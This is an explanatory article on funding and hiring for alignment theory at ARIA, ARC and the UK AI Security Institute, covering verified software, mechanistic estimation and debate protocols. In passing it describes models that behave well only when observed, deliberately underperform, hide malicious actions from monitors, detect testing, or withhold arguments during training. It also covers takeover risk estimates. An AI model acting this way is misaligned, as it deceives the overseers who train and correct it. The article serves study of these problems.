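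ARIA's new chief executive may have made the choice easier. Kathleen Fisher, who took over in February 2026, had run a programme called HACMS at the US defence research agency DARPA. Its teams put formally verified software into vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and hired attackers failed to break the protected components. Verified software was therefore a low-risk choice for a funder she led, though ARIA's published reasons don't depend on her arrival, and Dalrymple proposed the firewall before she started.

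Dalrymple stepped down as director in early 2026 and became technical advisor, and Ammann replaced him. *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that ARIA's directors normally serve three years, with a possible two-year extension. Dalrymple had served almost three, so his departure is only weak evidence that ARIA had lost confidence in him. The article also describes what short terms mean for the people ARIA funds: directors set their goals, redirect their work and cut projects that are not succeeding.

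It is unclear who directs the programme now. ARIA listed Ammann as Programme Director in mid-October 2026. By December 2, its team list no longer included her or anyone else with that title, though the same web page still had the notice of her appointment. Dalrymple remained as technical advisor, and Agustín Martínez Suñé, who moved to ARIA from a research post at Oxford, was in charge of science and technology. The director's post may have been vacant, or the page may have been out of date. If Ammann has left, the programme has lost two directors in one year, and a third would have about a year left to run it.

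### Where the £18m went

In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann says ARIA moved the £18m to the tooling part of the programme, which includes the theory strand, the software and the interfaces. All the tooling money had recipients by then. She does not divide the £18m between theory and software, so the amount that pays mathematicians is unknown.

The project lists suggest that little of the money created new theory posts. ARIA's list had the same 22 theory projects in June and August 2026, and the call that produced them had long since closed. Most of the money probably went into software, because Ammann's ambitions had grown most there, though ARIA could have enlarged some existing grants.

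Ammann wants a system in which many AI agents can work on the same large body of models and proofs at once. Each agent would keep its own copy and send its changes to the others later, much as programmers do with shared code. She wants the system to check proofs as changes are entered, the way an ordinary database checks each new entry against a rule such as "no account balance can be negative". It could then refuse any change that came without a valid proof. Building this takes people who know type theory (the branch of logic behind most proof-checking software), compilers and distributed databases, so a logician who programs well could do it but a category theorist who works only on paper could not.

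The published sums are also hard to reconcile with the £59m. Theory, software, the transferred £18m and the cybersecurity grants come to £57.7m, which leaves £1.3m for nine applications teams, six social and legal teams and the first phase of machine learning. Even if the 15 teams received all of that, they would average less than £90,000 each, which seems too little for projects with several staff. Some of the £18m may overlap with the other sums, or ARIA may have spent less of it than planned.

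### What the cybersecurity money buys

In May 2026, ARIA offered £20m for teams that would build important pieces of software and prove them secure. It planned to fund three to six building teams at £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one separate team to attack what they built. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to write and verify a component, the attackers have one week to try to break it, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and agreeing on the next target with ARIA.

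ARIA chose eight cybersecurity projects and gave them £22m in total. One aims to contain AI agents, and another to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices. The projects receive an average of £2.75m each over 15 months, about 17 times the average theory grant.

Much of this money pays for computing. ARIA expected each team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle. There are about eight cycles in fifteen months, so computing could take £1.6m of a £2.75m grant. If all eight projects have teams of the expected size, they employ 16 to 32 people for a total of 20 to 40 person-years. The theory strand pays for roughly the same amount of work with about one sixth of the money.

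The small teams reflect a bet that AI will do most of the proving. ARIA cites seL4, a small operating-system core whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or some 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, four people would verify about 1,700 lines in 15 months. That would be little for £2.75m, so the plan depends on verifying code much faster.

There is some evidence that AI models can write programs and prove that they meet a specification. ARIA points to a benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which a model has to write both the program and the proof. Existing models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find many proofs automatically, and on 27% in Lean, where the model has to write out more of the proof. The benchmark supplies the specifications, but a team protecting a phone or a power station has to work out the specification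 first, and a mistake there would make the proof worthless.

Whether these count as alignment jobs is debatable. The programme is called Safeguarded AI, and its project on containing AI agents clearly concerns AI safety. But proving that a network component has no exploitable bugs does not make any AI system better aligned, and ARIA itself describes the purpose as cyber defence. A count based on the funder's description should therefore exclude most of these posts, even though many of the people in them do the kind of formal proof work that alignment employers also want.

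ARIA kept the call open after the first awards. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, the next deadline was October 31, 2026, and ARIA planned to notify applicants on November 30. On December 2, ARIA's programme page still listed only the original eight projects. This doesn't show that nobody won, because ARIA usually announces awards some time after it notifies applicants. However, it had reserved the right to make no awards in any round.

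Funded projects must last at least ten months and finish by the end of November 2027, so they must start by around the end of January 2027. ARIA reviews applications every quarter, but as of November 2026 it had not set dates for the next round. Applicants in that round will probably hear too late to start a ten-month project, unless ARIA moves the end date. Ammann's thesis leaves open whether there will be another applications call in 2027.

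### Which skills gained, and what ends in 2027

Proof engineers, who write machine-checked proofs about real software, gained the most from the change. Before 2026, the programme mainly needed them to build its toolkit. Now it also pays them to use such tools, if they can work alongside security specialists and get good results from AI provers. ARIA asks for teams that combine all these skills and runs a website where applicants can look for partners. Someone with just one of these skills can still take part, but only by joining other people's projects.

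Some theorists gained too. Proving that a program is secure on a particular chip requires an exact mathematical description of what the chip does. For most processors, the only description is a manual with hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and its ambiguities are discovered when two manufacturers interpret it differently. ARIA also notes that researchers are still working out the rules for what one part of a processor sees when another part changes the memory. People who write formal semantics are well suited to these problems, but they would be working on chips, whereas the theory strand had hired them to work on models of the whole physical world.

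Machine-learning researchers lost the most funding, because the £18m organisation would have employed many of them. They also have the most alternatives, because many companies want to hire them. Engineers who model power grids or supply chains lost the second phase of the applications strand, which would have given the best teams another year or more of work. One team in that strand, led by a start-up called HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business to find out where verified AI would be useful.

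Ammann's thesis still relies on category theory as the foundation for everything else. ARIA kept its promises to category theorists who already had grants, but it has no new money for theory. Under the original timetable, the theorists would give the software teams a full definition of the modelling language in September 2026, more than a year before the programme's end. After that, the software teams would need them mostly for corrections and advice, so demand for pure theory would probably have fallen in the programme's last year even without the change of course.

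Ammann says the whole programme concludes at the end of 2027. The software teams were due to finish their work in August or September that year, and the cybersecurity contracts end in November. Dozens of people with similar skills could therefore be looking for work at about the same time, when their funder has no more posts to offer. University postdocs can apply for ordinary research grants in logic or verification, but independent researchers and small organisations have fewer alternatives.

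The original plan partly addressed this. Once the toolkit was ready, the £18m machine-learning organisation would take over its maintenance, and the rule about outside funding would help the organisation survive without ARIA. When ARIA cancelled the award, the plan lost the only employer meant to outlast the programme. Ammann says she has yet to settle how the toolkit will be maintained after 2027. She hopes that researchers, start-ups and AI companies will build on it, since ARIA releases the tooling as open source by default. Even if many people use it, the theorists' jobs would still depend on someone deciding to fund them.

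## What does ARC's theory team work on, and whom does it hire?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers theorists permanent jobs, whereas ARIA's grants finish by the end of 2027. ARC had only five full-time researchers in September 2026, and nearly everything they publish is part of a single research plan.

ARC and ARIA both start from the concern that testing a model on a sample of inputs reveals little about how it behaves on other inputs. ARIA asked for proofs, while ARC's researchers want estimates derived from how the network computes its outputs. Such an estimate may rest on an unproved assumption, such as that two parts of the network vary independently.

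### From explanations to training

Paul Christiano set out the plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The plan is to explain why a neural network behaves as it does on its training data, use that explanation to predict what the network will do on other inputs, and then train the network against those predictions.

Ordinary training can only score behaviour that developers observe, so a network that always behaves well gets the same score as one that behaves well only when someone is checking. If ARC could predict how each network would behave unobserved, training could penalise the second one.

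*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version. Developers build a detector, perhaps from several copies of GPT-5, that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. They search for kinds of input that make a catastrophe likely, and train the model to make one unlikely on those inputs. Both steps require estimating the probability of a catastrophe. If that probability is one in a billion billion, estimating it by sampling would take about a billion billion runs.

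Suppose, however, that the detector reacts only when three independent conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to measure the three probabilities separately, and multiplying them gives one in a billion billion. This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If they have a common cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. Much of ARC's mathematics is therefore about how the parts of a network vary together.

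An algorithm, rather than a person, would take these explanations as input and return a number. Neyman and colleagues expect an explanation to be as large as the network in some cases, and just as incomprehensible. In the comments under his post, Christiano gives the example of a chess program that sometimes deliberately plays badly. The method would lower its estimate of the program's chance of winning in those games, but it would never produce the sentence "the model is not trying". For a more dangerous system, the method might estimate how likely investigators would be to find something badly wrong if they looked into an incident.

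### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC's researchers settled on sampling as the standard for judging whether an explanation was good enough. Mike Winer, a physicist on the team, writes in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that for any architecture and any degree of precision, there should be a mechanistic estimator that "at least matches the performance of sampling".

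Neyman and colleagues state it more exactly. For every network architecture M there is an estimator G. For every setting θ of the network's weights there is an explanation π, at most a fixed multiple of the weights in length. For every tolerance ε above zero, three things then hold:

- G finishes within a fixed multiple of the time it takes to run M on 1/ε² inputs.
- G's squared error is, on average, no larger than the error of sampling that many inputs: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
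- G is mechanistic.

Here x is the random input, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over x. The extra input c prevents the explanation π from being just the right answer, because G has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, and π is too short to list all the answers.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that an estimator must never assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which makes about a million combinations, and a crude argument puts its average output at zero. If someone tries 100 combinations and gets 1 each time, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives about 0.0001, because it averages the 100 ones with zero for the untested cases, since nothing yet links them to the tested ones. This is sensible if the network might behave well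 on exactly the inputs that people test, though it looks perverse for a simple function.

The principle requires a method only to match sampling, not beat it, because some networks have no structure to exploit. Neyman and colleagues expect that a method that matches sampling on every network would easily beat it on trained ones, since training gives them a lot of structure. They also need a way to find the explanation, so a second version of the principle requires an algorithm that follows the training process and builds the explanation in about the same time. That would roughly double the computation needed for training, which they call a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

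### Why depth makes estimation hard

For a single unit, mechanistic estimation is easy. Take two random inputs, each from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A ReLU unit multiplies them by its weights, here 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sum follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average of the positive part is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the unit's mean output is

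5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.995.

Sampling converges to the same number slowly. The unit's output has a standard deviation of about 2.92, so 10,000 samples give a standard error of 2.92 / 100, or about 0.03. Getting one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many samples.

The problem starts in the second layer, whose inputs are neither independent nor normally distributed. If a is the output of the unit above and b is the output of a unit with weights −3 and −4, each has a mean of 1.995, and whenever one is positive the other is zero. A second-layer ReLU unit could take either their difference or their sum as its input.

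| Second-layer unit | True mean | Treating a and b as independent | Treating a and b as a joint bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a − b) | 1.995 | 1.410 | 1.995 |
| ReLU(a + b) | 3.989 | 3.989 | 4.120 |

Assuming independence makes the first answer 29% too low. The joint bell curve, with the correct means, variances and covariance, corrects the first answer but makes the second 3% too high, because it allows a + b to be negative, which never happens. In a deep network, each layer passes such errors on to the next.

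ARC addresses this by tracking more statistics. Means and covariances are the first two orders of a series of statistics called cumulants. Cumulants of the third order and above are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The algorithm, cumulant propagation, starts with the known cumulants of the input and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. The computation required rises quickly with the order, because a layer of 256 units has about 33,000 pairs, 2.8 million triples and 175 million groups of four.

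### Results since 2025

ARC's first success under the new standard was on a geometry problem, estimating what share of a high-dimensional sphere remains after cutting it with random planes through its centre and keeping one side of each cut. Neyman and colleagues reported a mechanistic algorithm that competes with sampling on this problem, and extended it to random logic formulas and to a quantity called the permanent of a random matrix. These problems don't involve neural networks, but estimating a random network's average output requires some of the same tools.

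*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) turns to neural networks. It studies untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. For any fixed depth, the paper proves that cumulant propagation reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width, provided the target error is small enough. Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments mostly use ReLU.

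In those experiments, at a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues checked every estimate against about 17 billion samples. They conjecture that the error grows no faster than (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order tracked. With K = 3, increasing the number of hidden layers from four to 32 would multiply that limit by 512.

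The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a switch that turns on only above a high threshold, and estimated how often it turns on. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take, the algorithm had an error below 30% for events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000. That many samples would usually include no such event.

Wu and colleagues count arithmetic operations, but in practice minor steps that they have not optimised take up most of the running time. Training a small network with their estimates in place of samples worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees hold only for random weights and training makes the weights less random.

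This work also illustrates what ARC pays theorists for. Two different units in a wide random network are weakly correlated, so a rough formula for their covariance causes little error. But a unit is perfectly correlated with itself, and using the same formula for its variance leaves an error that does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues found this problem in their error analysis and changed the algorithm to correct it. When they removed that correction and a related one, the algorithm no longer performed as well as sampling in wide networks. An experimenter could have noticed the failure, but finding its cause would have been harder without the error analysis.

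### A prize for deeper networks

To get outside help with depth, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened a contest in 2026 to improve on ARC's algorithms. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes. A participant's account, jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*, later put the total above $150,000, including $50,000 for Phase 1. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* also offered $500 to $5,000 for useful feedback and other contributions.

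The Phase 1 network has 32 layers of 256 units. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (2026), a report by the entrant skibidi toilet, gives the rules. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget that an entry uses, and the whole budget allows roughly 65,000 runs of the network. Taking more samples doesn't improve the score of plain sampling, since doubling the samples halves the squared error and doubles the share. An entry can improve its score only by using compute more efficiently than plain sampling does.

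The same entrant used the fact that doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. The entrant could therefore average exactly over the input's length and approximate only the average over its direction. Cubature does this by averaging over carefully chosen directions, which still requires running the network on examples. An entry like this could score well without being mechanistic in ARC's sense, because the contest rewards accuracy on random networks, which is only part of what ARC wants.

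The contest offers little as employment, since the Phase 1 prizes together equal four months of pay at the bottom of ARC's salary range. But the problem is well-posed, which suits a prize, and a strong entry would give an unknown mathematician the kind of record ARC looks for.

### What is missing from the plan

All the problems ARC has solved so far concern random objects, not the trained models that people worry about. Neyman and colleagues reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, but no solution. In trained networks, the low-order cumulants need not be the largest, so dropping the higher-order ones can make the estimate very inaccurate.

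Christiano says ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He would consider it a huge milestone to explain AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained models, one of which has only 432 parameters. A commenter replied that he had computed that model's accuracy exactly from its weights. The commenter's code is private, so outsiders cannot check the claim, and computing the exact accuracy of one small model would not amount to a method that scales.

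Winer also acknowledges that ARC has no settled way to write down the structure in a network and does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. Its researchers plan to record structure while training creates it, because cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a finished program so thoroughly that inspecting it reveals only its inputs and outputs. They have spent little time on real-world data, where nobody can write down the distribution of inputs. ARC hopes to detect when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons, but Winer says nobody has turned that hope into a precise conjecture.

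He considers the choice of what to align a model to the most neglected part. One commenter on Christiano's post pressed this point, arguing that whether an action counts as help or manipulation depends on what people wanted and knew, and that those facts are not in the network's weights. Another commenter asked what would preserve a goal's intended meaning between explanation and training. Christiano answered that the current work needs only precisely defined quantities, and that his ideas for the harder cases are far from complete. These doubts do not undermine the mathematics, but they mean that ARC could succeed at estimation and still have an important part of alignment left to do.

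### How ARC hires

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paused hiring in January 2024, reopened, and paused again in April 2025. An October 2025 copy of its advert for researchers still included a notice of the second pause, with reopening expected in August. Hiring had resumed by November 18, 2025, when Neyman and colleagues invited applications in a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

ARC's 2025 advert had two streams, one for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and one for people with some theory and some experience of machine-learning experiments. In 2023 ARC had advertised only for theorists, so the second stream opened the jobs to more people. Wu and colleagues' paper contains both proofs and measurements, which shows why ARC would want both skills.

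Applicants in the theory stream went through the same steps as in 2023, including the three-hour test and the day on site. ARC was still designing the process for the other stream. Most successful applicants would again begin as visitors, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* says a visit typically lasts ten weeks. ARC expected to invite a third to a half of visitors to stay on, slightly less than the half it had expected in 2023.

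ARC reported having between zero and three temporary members at a time. If it averaged one and a half, each staying ten weeks, it would have about eight visitors a year and, at those rates, make three or four invitations. The permanent team has grown by far less. Perhaps few of the temporary members were on trial, or the pauses left long gaps between visits, or some people declined or soon left.

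The pay range was still $150,000 to $400,000, though nearly four years of inflation had reduced its value. ARC preferred people in Berkeley but would consider remote or part-time work. It could also sponsor foreign staff for H-1B work visas outside the annual limit, which matters because many candidates in the field are foreign postdocs.

### Who works there now

ARC had two researchers in early 2022 and three in mid-2023. According to the 2025 advert, it had four permanent team members, which may have included operations staff. On September 20, 2026, ARC listed five full-time researchers (Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer) and one person in operations. It has therefore added about one researcher every year and a half since early 2022.

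More people have worked at ARC than these totals suggest. Of the three permanent researchers in 2023, Mark Xu is no longer on the list, and Christiano left for government and came back. Eric Neyman, first author of the 2025 progress report, and George Robinson, one of the four joint first authors of the 2026 paper, are not listed either, though Robinson may have been a visitor. David Matolcsi, who wrote a series of posts on obstacles to the plan, appears on ARC's website as a former researcher.

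At least two of the newer researchers have recent ties to academic research. Winer was a physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study when he invited a fellow physicist to visit ARC in 2025. Wu had a US government graduate fellowship during part of the work on the 2026 paper. This fits ARC's statement that applicants need no background in alignment. The visitor describes days of arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard, in an organisation that runs much like a university computer science group.

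Some of the work ARC wants from theorists may never become paid jobs. Winer says academics could easily divide up the search for new estimators, each taking a class of functions they already know well. One could extend the MLP results to transformers, the architecture of current language models, and another could work on problems from condensed-matter physics. This would suit salaried professors better than young researchers who need an income, unless the work came with a grant.

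### Christiano's return and the promise of growth

Christiano, ARC's founder, returned as executive director in the summer of 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano wrote that ARC would probably grow rapidly over the next few months, and that its research plan would be his main focus for six months. Because the team has only five people, his attention is a large share of its resources, and he has other commitments. He works one day a week at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and on September 9 he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee.

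When Christiano returned, ARC described two jobs in detail, neither of them for theorists. A chief of staff would run hiring and operations. An engineer serving as automation lead would build tools, get access to AI models and computing, and make sure ARC was automating its own research as fast as possible. Christiano also promised a new hiring round for researchers within a few months and invited people to register their interest.

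ARC's blog had announced no such hiring round by November 12, 2026. This is weak evidence that the round had not opened, since the blog had not announced Christiano's return either. September was too early for the team list to show rapid growth. So far, no new theory positions have visibly followed from the promise.

### The case for betting on theory

Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He argues that these methods are likely to fail together. If capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the details, every method that relies on adjusting those details stops working. If models can hide malicious actions so well that humans fail to recognise them even when someone points them out, monitoring fails too. Developers could slow down, but he expects that to gain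 months or years, during which people would have little attention for new ideas. So he wants someone to develop an alternative in advance.

He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is about as easy as training the network. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.

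These numbers are judgements, but they are consistent with each other. A 10% chance of removing the whole 20% risk would reduce the risk by two percentage points on average, and Christiano claims a reduction of 0.4. The difference allows for success that comes too late, removes only part of the risk, or would have happened without ARC. The time available is the least certain part of the estimate. In his statement on joining OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that AI could fully automate AI research within several months, or take several years. If it takes only months, a mathematician who joined in 2027 would have almost no time to contribute.

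He also tells job applicants that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC can test the plan, for instance by trying to explain the AlgZoo models, and Winer says continued failure on small examples would be a serious warning. This is useful for applicants to know, because a "permanent" job at ARC may depend on results from the employee's first year. ARC has survived changes of direction before, but a researcher hired for skill with cumulants might not suit the next plan.

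Christiano himself makes the best argument against joining. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle, but that AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. In that case, technical people would be most useful improving how companies use those methods, and ARC's mathematics would address a problem that already had a solution. He accepts that reducing this kind of failure is the natural default for technical people.

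In the strongest reply, a commenter disputed that workable methods exist, arguing that most of what companies do for alignment is reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards and that no technique in use today has a real chance of scaling to superhuman systems. The commenter added that recent hacking incidents had occurred at similar rates across companies' models, even though the companies invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano replied that he counts hand-adjusted rewards among existing methods and gives them a better chance of scaling than the commenter did.

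If the commenter is right, careful implementation will not be enough, and the case for new theory is stronger than Christiano argues. But the comparison of incidents is only an impression. No published rates support it, and not all companies test their models the same way.

Christiano's objection is also stronger for some people than for others. An engineer who could improve monitoring at an AI company gives up a lot by joining ARC. But for someone trained in probability or statistical physics, with no experience of large experiments, the realistic alternative may be ordinary academic research, so even a 10% chance of success could be a reasonable bet.

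## What theory does the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pay for?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, leads an international fund called the Alignment Project. The fund gives grants to outside researchers for work on alignment and on containing AI models that may act against their users. Theorists can apply for these grants and stay at their universities.

The Alignment Project opened on July 30, 2025 with £15m, or about $20m. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12m that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI. Its 16 backers, counting the institute, include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, ARIA, the foundation Schmidt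 Sciences, and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, researchers at any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team in the world could apply. Each of the 16 funders could score proposals by its own criteria, but there was one call and one shortlist. Because the funders choose together, someone looking for work has closer to one potential employer than 16.

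Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded. The winners are in eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. If the 60 projects share the whole £27m, they average £450,000 each, nearly three times the estimated average for ARIA's theory grants.

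In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said that a second round would open that summer. By August, the institute said on the fund's homepage, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. It gave no reason, but said it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The first round, which was open for six weeks, has been the only one so far.

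### How much of the money goes to theory

The institute told applicants it had no preference between theory and experiment. Eight awards publicised by the institute or the winners' employers give a rough idea of the balance. A project counts as theory here if its main promised result is a definition, a theorem or a mathematical model, and as experiment if it mainly builds, trains or tests AI systems.

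Four of the eight are theory by this rule. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one on mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules under which people with private information and their own aims still behave as the designer wants. They also plan to study how an AI system's behaviour changes if its designers make it forget things, which economists can't do with human workers.

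Stanford has two more awards, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. For one, Benjamin Van Roy is to write a general mathematical model of how a training process can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads the other, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. The fourth award went to the economists Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) gives their project's title as "Designing Human-AI Interactions: Misalignment, Robustness, and Trust". Their field suggests that the work is theoretical, but the title alone is weak evidence.

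The other four are mostly experimental. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing an AI system meant to be safe by design. A team at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen studies whether models can tell when someone is testing them. At Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, Linglong Kong is testing a statistical method for correcting models as they learn. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford work on a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Their project uses a good deal of theory, but the grant pays them to test the algorithm at scale.

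An even split among eight projects is weak evidence about the other 52, especially as the institute chose three of the eight to show the range of its portfolio. But even a quarter of the £27m, or £6.75m, would pay for about 68 person-years of theory at the £100,000 a year used above for ARIA. That is almost twice the estimate for ARIA's whole theory strand. The real number of person-years could be lower because some of the money will go on professors' time and computing.

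The institute has published a long list of questions for complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory or communication a problem requires, but none of the four theory projects is about complexity theory. Many of the questions concern debate, a plan to have two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, proposed debate in 2018 with Christiano and Dario Amodei.

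### Debate between ideal debaters

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) restates the basic theorem about debate. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who works in polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's effort grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

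For example, a program might run for about a billion steps, or 2^30. Alice, the first debater, claims that it ends by printing "yes". She writes down what the computer's memory holds halfway through. Bob, her opponent, picks the half that he says contains a mistake. Alice then writes down the memory contents halfway through that half, and Bob picks again. After 30 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

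If Alice's answer is false, at least one of the two halves of her account must be false in every round. Bob keeps choosing a false half until the judge sees a step that doesn't follow. If her answer is true, she describes the real run, and every step Bob could choose will pass. Doubling the length of the program adds only one round.

The weakness is that both debaters must know what the memory contains. A 300-round debate would settle the result of a computation with 2^300 steps, but no physical computer could carry out that computation, so no real debater could take part.

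*Debate is efficient with your time* studies a different quantity, the number of bits of the transcript that the judge has to read. It connects that number to the problem of proving that some functions need large circuits, a central open question in complexity theory. This connection might give academics who care little about AI safety a reason to work on debate.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

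In 2020, Beth Barnes described a more practical difficulty, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Bob may have good evidence that the conclusion is false, but if he has to name the faulty step, he can only guess, and he loses 999 times out of 1,000. If the judge let him win without naming a fault, he could defeat true arguments too.

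The 2023 theorem on doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments only where the honest debater can write out reasoning that a careful human could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three authors, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, covers more cases. Alice, now the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then looks for a wrong estimate and continues the debate there.

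The proof shows that Bob can choose estimates for which any test Alice can run gives nearly the same average result as it would on the true answers. In the example, he could give every step a 99.9% chance of being right. Alice would win by pointing to a step where that number is badly wrong, but she doesn't know of one either.

This alone isn't enough. If errors are independent, an argument with 1,000 steps that are each 99.9% likely to be correct has only a 37% chance of being sound, while one whose steps are all certain is sure to be sound. A judge would need roughly a thousand checks to tell 99.9% from 100% for a single step. The theorem therefore assumes stability, which means that small errors in the estimates for the sub-claims don't change the conclusion much. An argument that rests on many separate pieces of evidence can meet this condition, but a long argument in which every step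 must hold can't.

### What the institute wants proved

The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* presents the gaps in this result as problems for applicants to solve. Some concern computing power. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows with the depth of the debate and the number of sub-claims. The proof that a good enough Bob exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. The institute suspects that this is unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample. Alice's work also includes a factor of 2^q, where q is the number of sub-claims, so 20 sub-claims multiply it by about a million.

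Other problems concern what the theorem means. It guarantees correct answers only for questions that have a stable argument, and nobody will know in advance which questions have one. The institute would like a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that researchers could at least show that a debate returns the model's real best guess. It also wants to know when two pieces of evidence are independent. Ten studies that all use the same faulty data set, for example, should count as one reason to believe something rather than ten.

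The list also covers biases that human judges share, and the risk that a debater withholds its best arguments so that training never reinforces them. Theorems about debate describe what happens once both players have settled on good strategies, so they can't rule out a model that stops training from reaching those strategies.

A theorist could start on several of these questions without running any models. Some, such as whether the exponential-time algorithm is necessary, have a definite answer. Deciding what "honest" should mean is a less clearly defined task and harder to plan for in a two-year grant.

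### A simpler protocol in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) made the most substantial progress since then. Its four authors work at UT Austin, UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind. In the paper's example from social science, Alice claims that a modelling assumption is justified, and both sides agree to accept the claim if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Each paper is a sub-claim.

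Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support her. If her overall claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of finding an error, even if he doesn't know where the errors are. If Alice says that only 50 papers support her, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 2%. The new protocol lets Bob object that such a claim is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

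Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Give each sub-claim i a weight w_i of zero or more, such that

sum of w_i over B ≥ 1, for every set B of errors that would reverse the conclusion.

Then ρ is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition. If Bob picks sub-claim i with probability w_i / ρ, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

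Bob's choice becomes the next claim to debate, and a human judges the last claim. After d levels, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d, so he needs at most ρ^d attempts on average. The table is for three levels with the same split at each.

| Papers that Alice counts as support, of 99 | Errors needed to reverse the majority | ρ | Bob's chance at each level | Average attempts needed, at most |
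|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% | 8 |
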